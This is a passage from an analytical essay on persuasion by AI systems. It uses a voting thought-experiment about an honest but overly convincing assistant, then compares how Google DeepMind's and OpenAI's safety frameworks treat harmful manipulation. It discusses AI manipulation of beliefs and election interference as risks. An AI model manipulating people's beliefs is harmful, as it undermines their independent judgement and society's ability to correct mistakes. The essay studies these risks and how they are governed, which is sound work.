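An AI that argues honestly could still cause a problem by being too convincing. If 1,001 voters each judge a policy correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will almost certainly be right. Suppose they all consult the same assistant instead, which is right 95 per cent of the time and convinces everyone. Each voter's judgement improves, but the majority is now wrong one time in twenty, and nobody is left to point out the mistake. Real voters are never this independent, so the loss would be smaller in practice.

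This is not clearly wrong under any of the four targets. Each voter has better beliefs, and the assistant may have no incentive to change those beliefs and no aim except to inform. It has used only sound arguments, and it would do very well on the true-versus-false test.

Calling this manipulation would be a stretch, since the voters got good reasons, but it damages the group's ability to correct its mistakes. A test of effects could include that damage if the auditor measured opinions across the whole population. She would then have to decide how much disagreement is worth keeping, since some disputes, such as whether smoking causes cancer, are not worth prolonging. She might also have no control group if everyone already used the assistant.

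Under an incentive test, there is more to examine if the assistant's owner benefits from the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. They also say cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals and leave citizens better informed. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI persuasion has to be compared with what people would otherwise have heard.

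### Persuasion in the companies' risk frameworks

Several AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities that will lead them to take extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its version of 17 April 2026, sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

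Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, the company has to make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends protecting the model from theft, but advises against very costly security because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

This threshold concerns effects, specifically what a model could do to people if misused, rather than the model's own tendency to manipulate. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for a "substantial" change, so it is hard to say whether a change of 12.9 points after a conversation, or 1.9 points months later, would count.

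The company may also take into account that other firms' models are equally capable and less well protected. That is reasonable for one company deciding on one release, but the persuasion experiments used models from four companies, and each could make the same argument about the other three. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

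OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). An early beta version had listed it among four categories of risk that OpenAI would track on a scale from low to critical. In announcing the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a research category, the label for risks that OpenAI was still studying. A RAND Europe researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

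OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in May with a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a systemic risk. It sets capability tiers for the other three risks on its list but none for manipulation, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing models beforehand.

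Monitoring is useful for detecting influence operations because a company can look for groups of accounts spreading the same message. It is less useful for measuring how much a model influences its users, since ordinary use provides no control group. A trial before release can measure this, as Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation show.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm also fits persuasion badly. Its main examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but a gradual change in public opinion may not involve any incident.

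Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. No new version appears to have come out by early October, so the framework still does not track persuasion.
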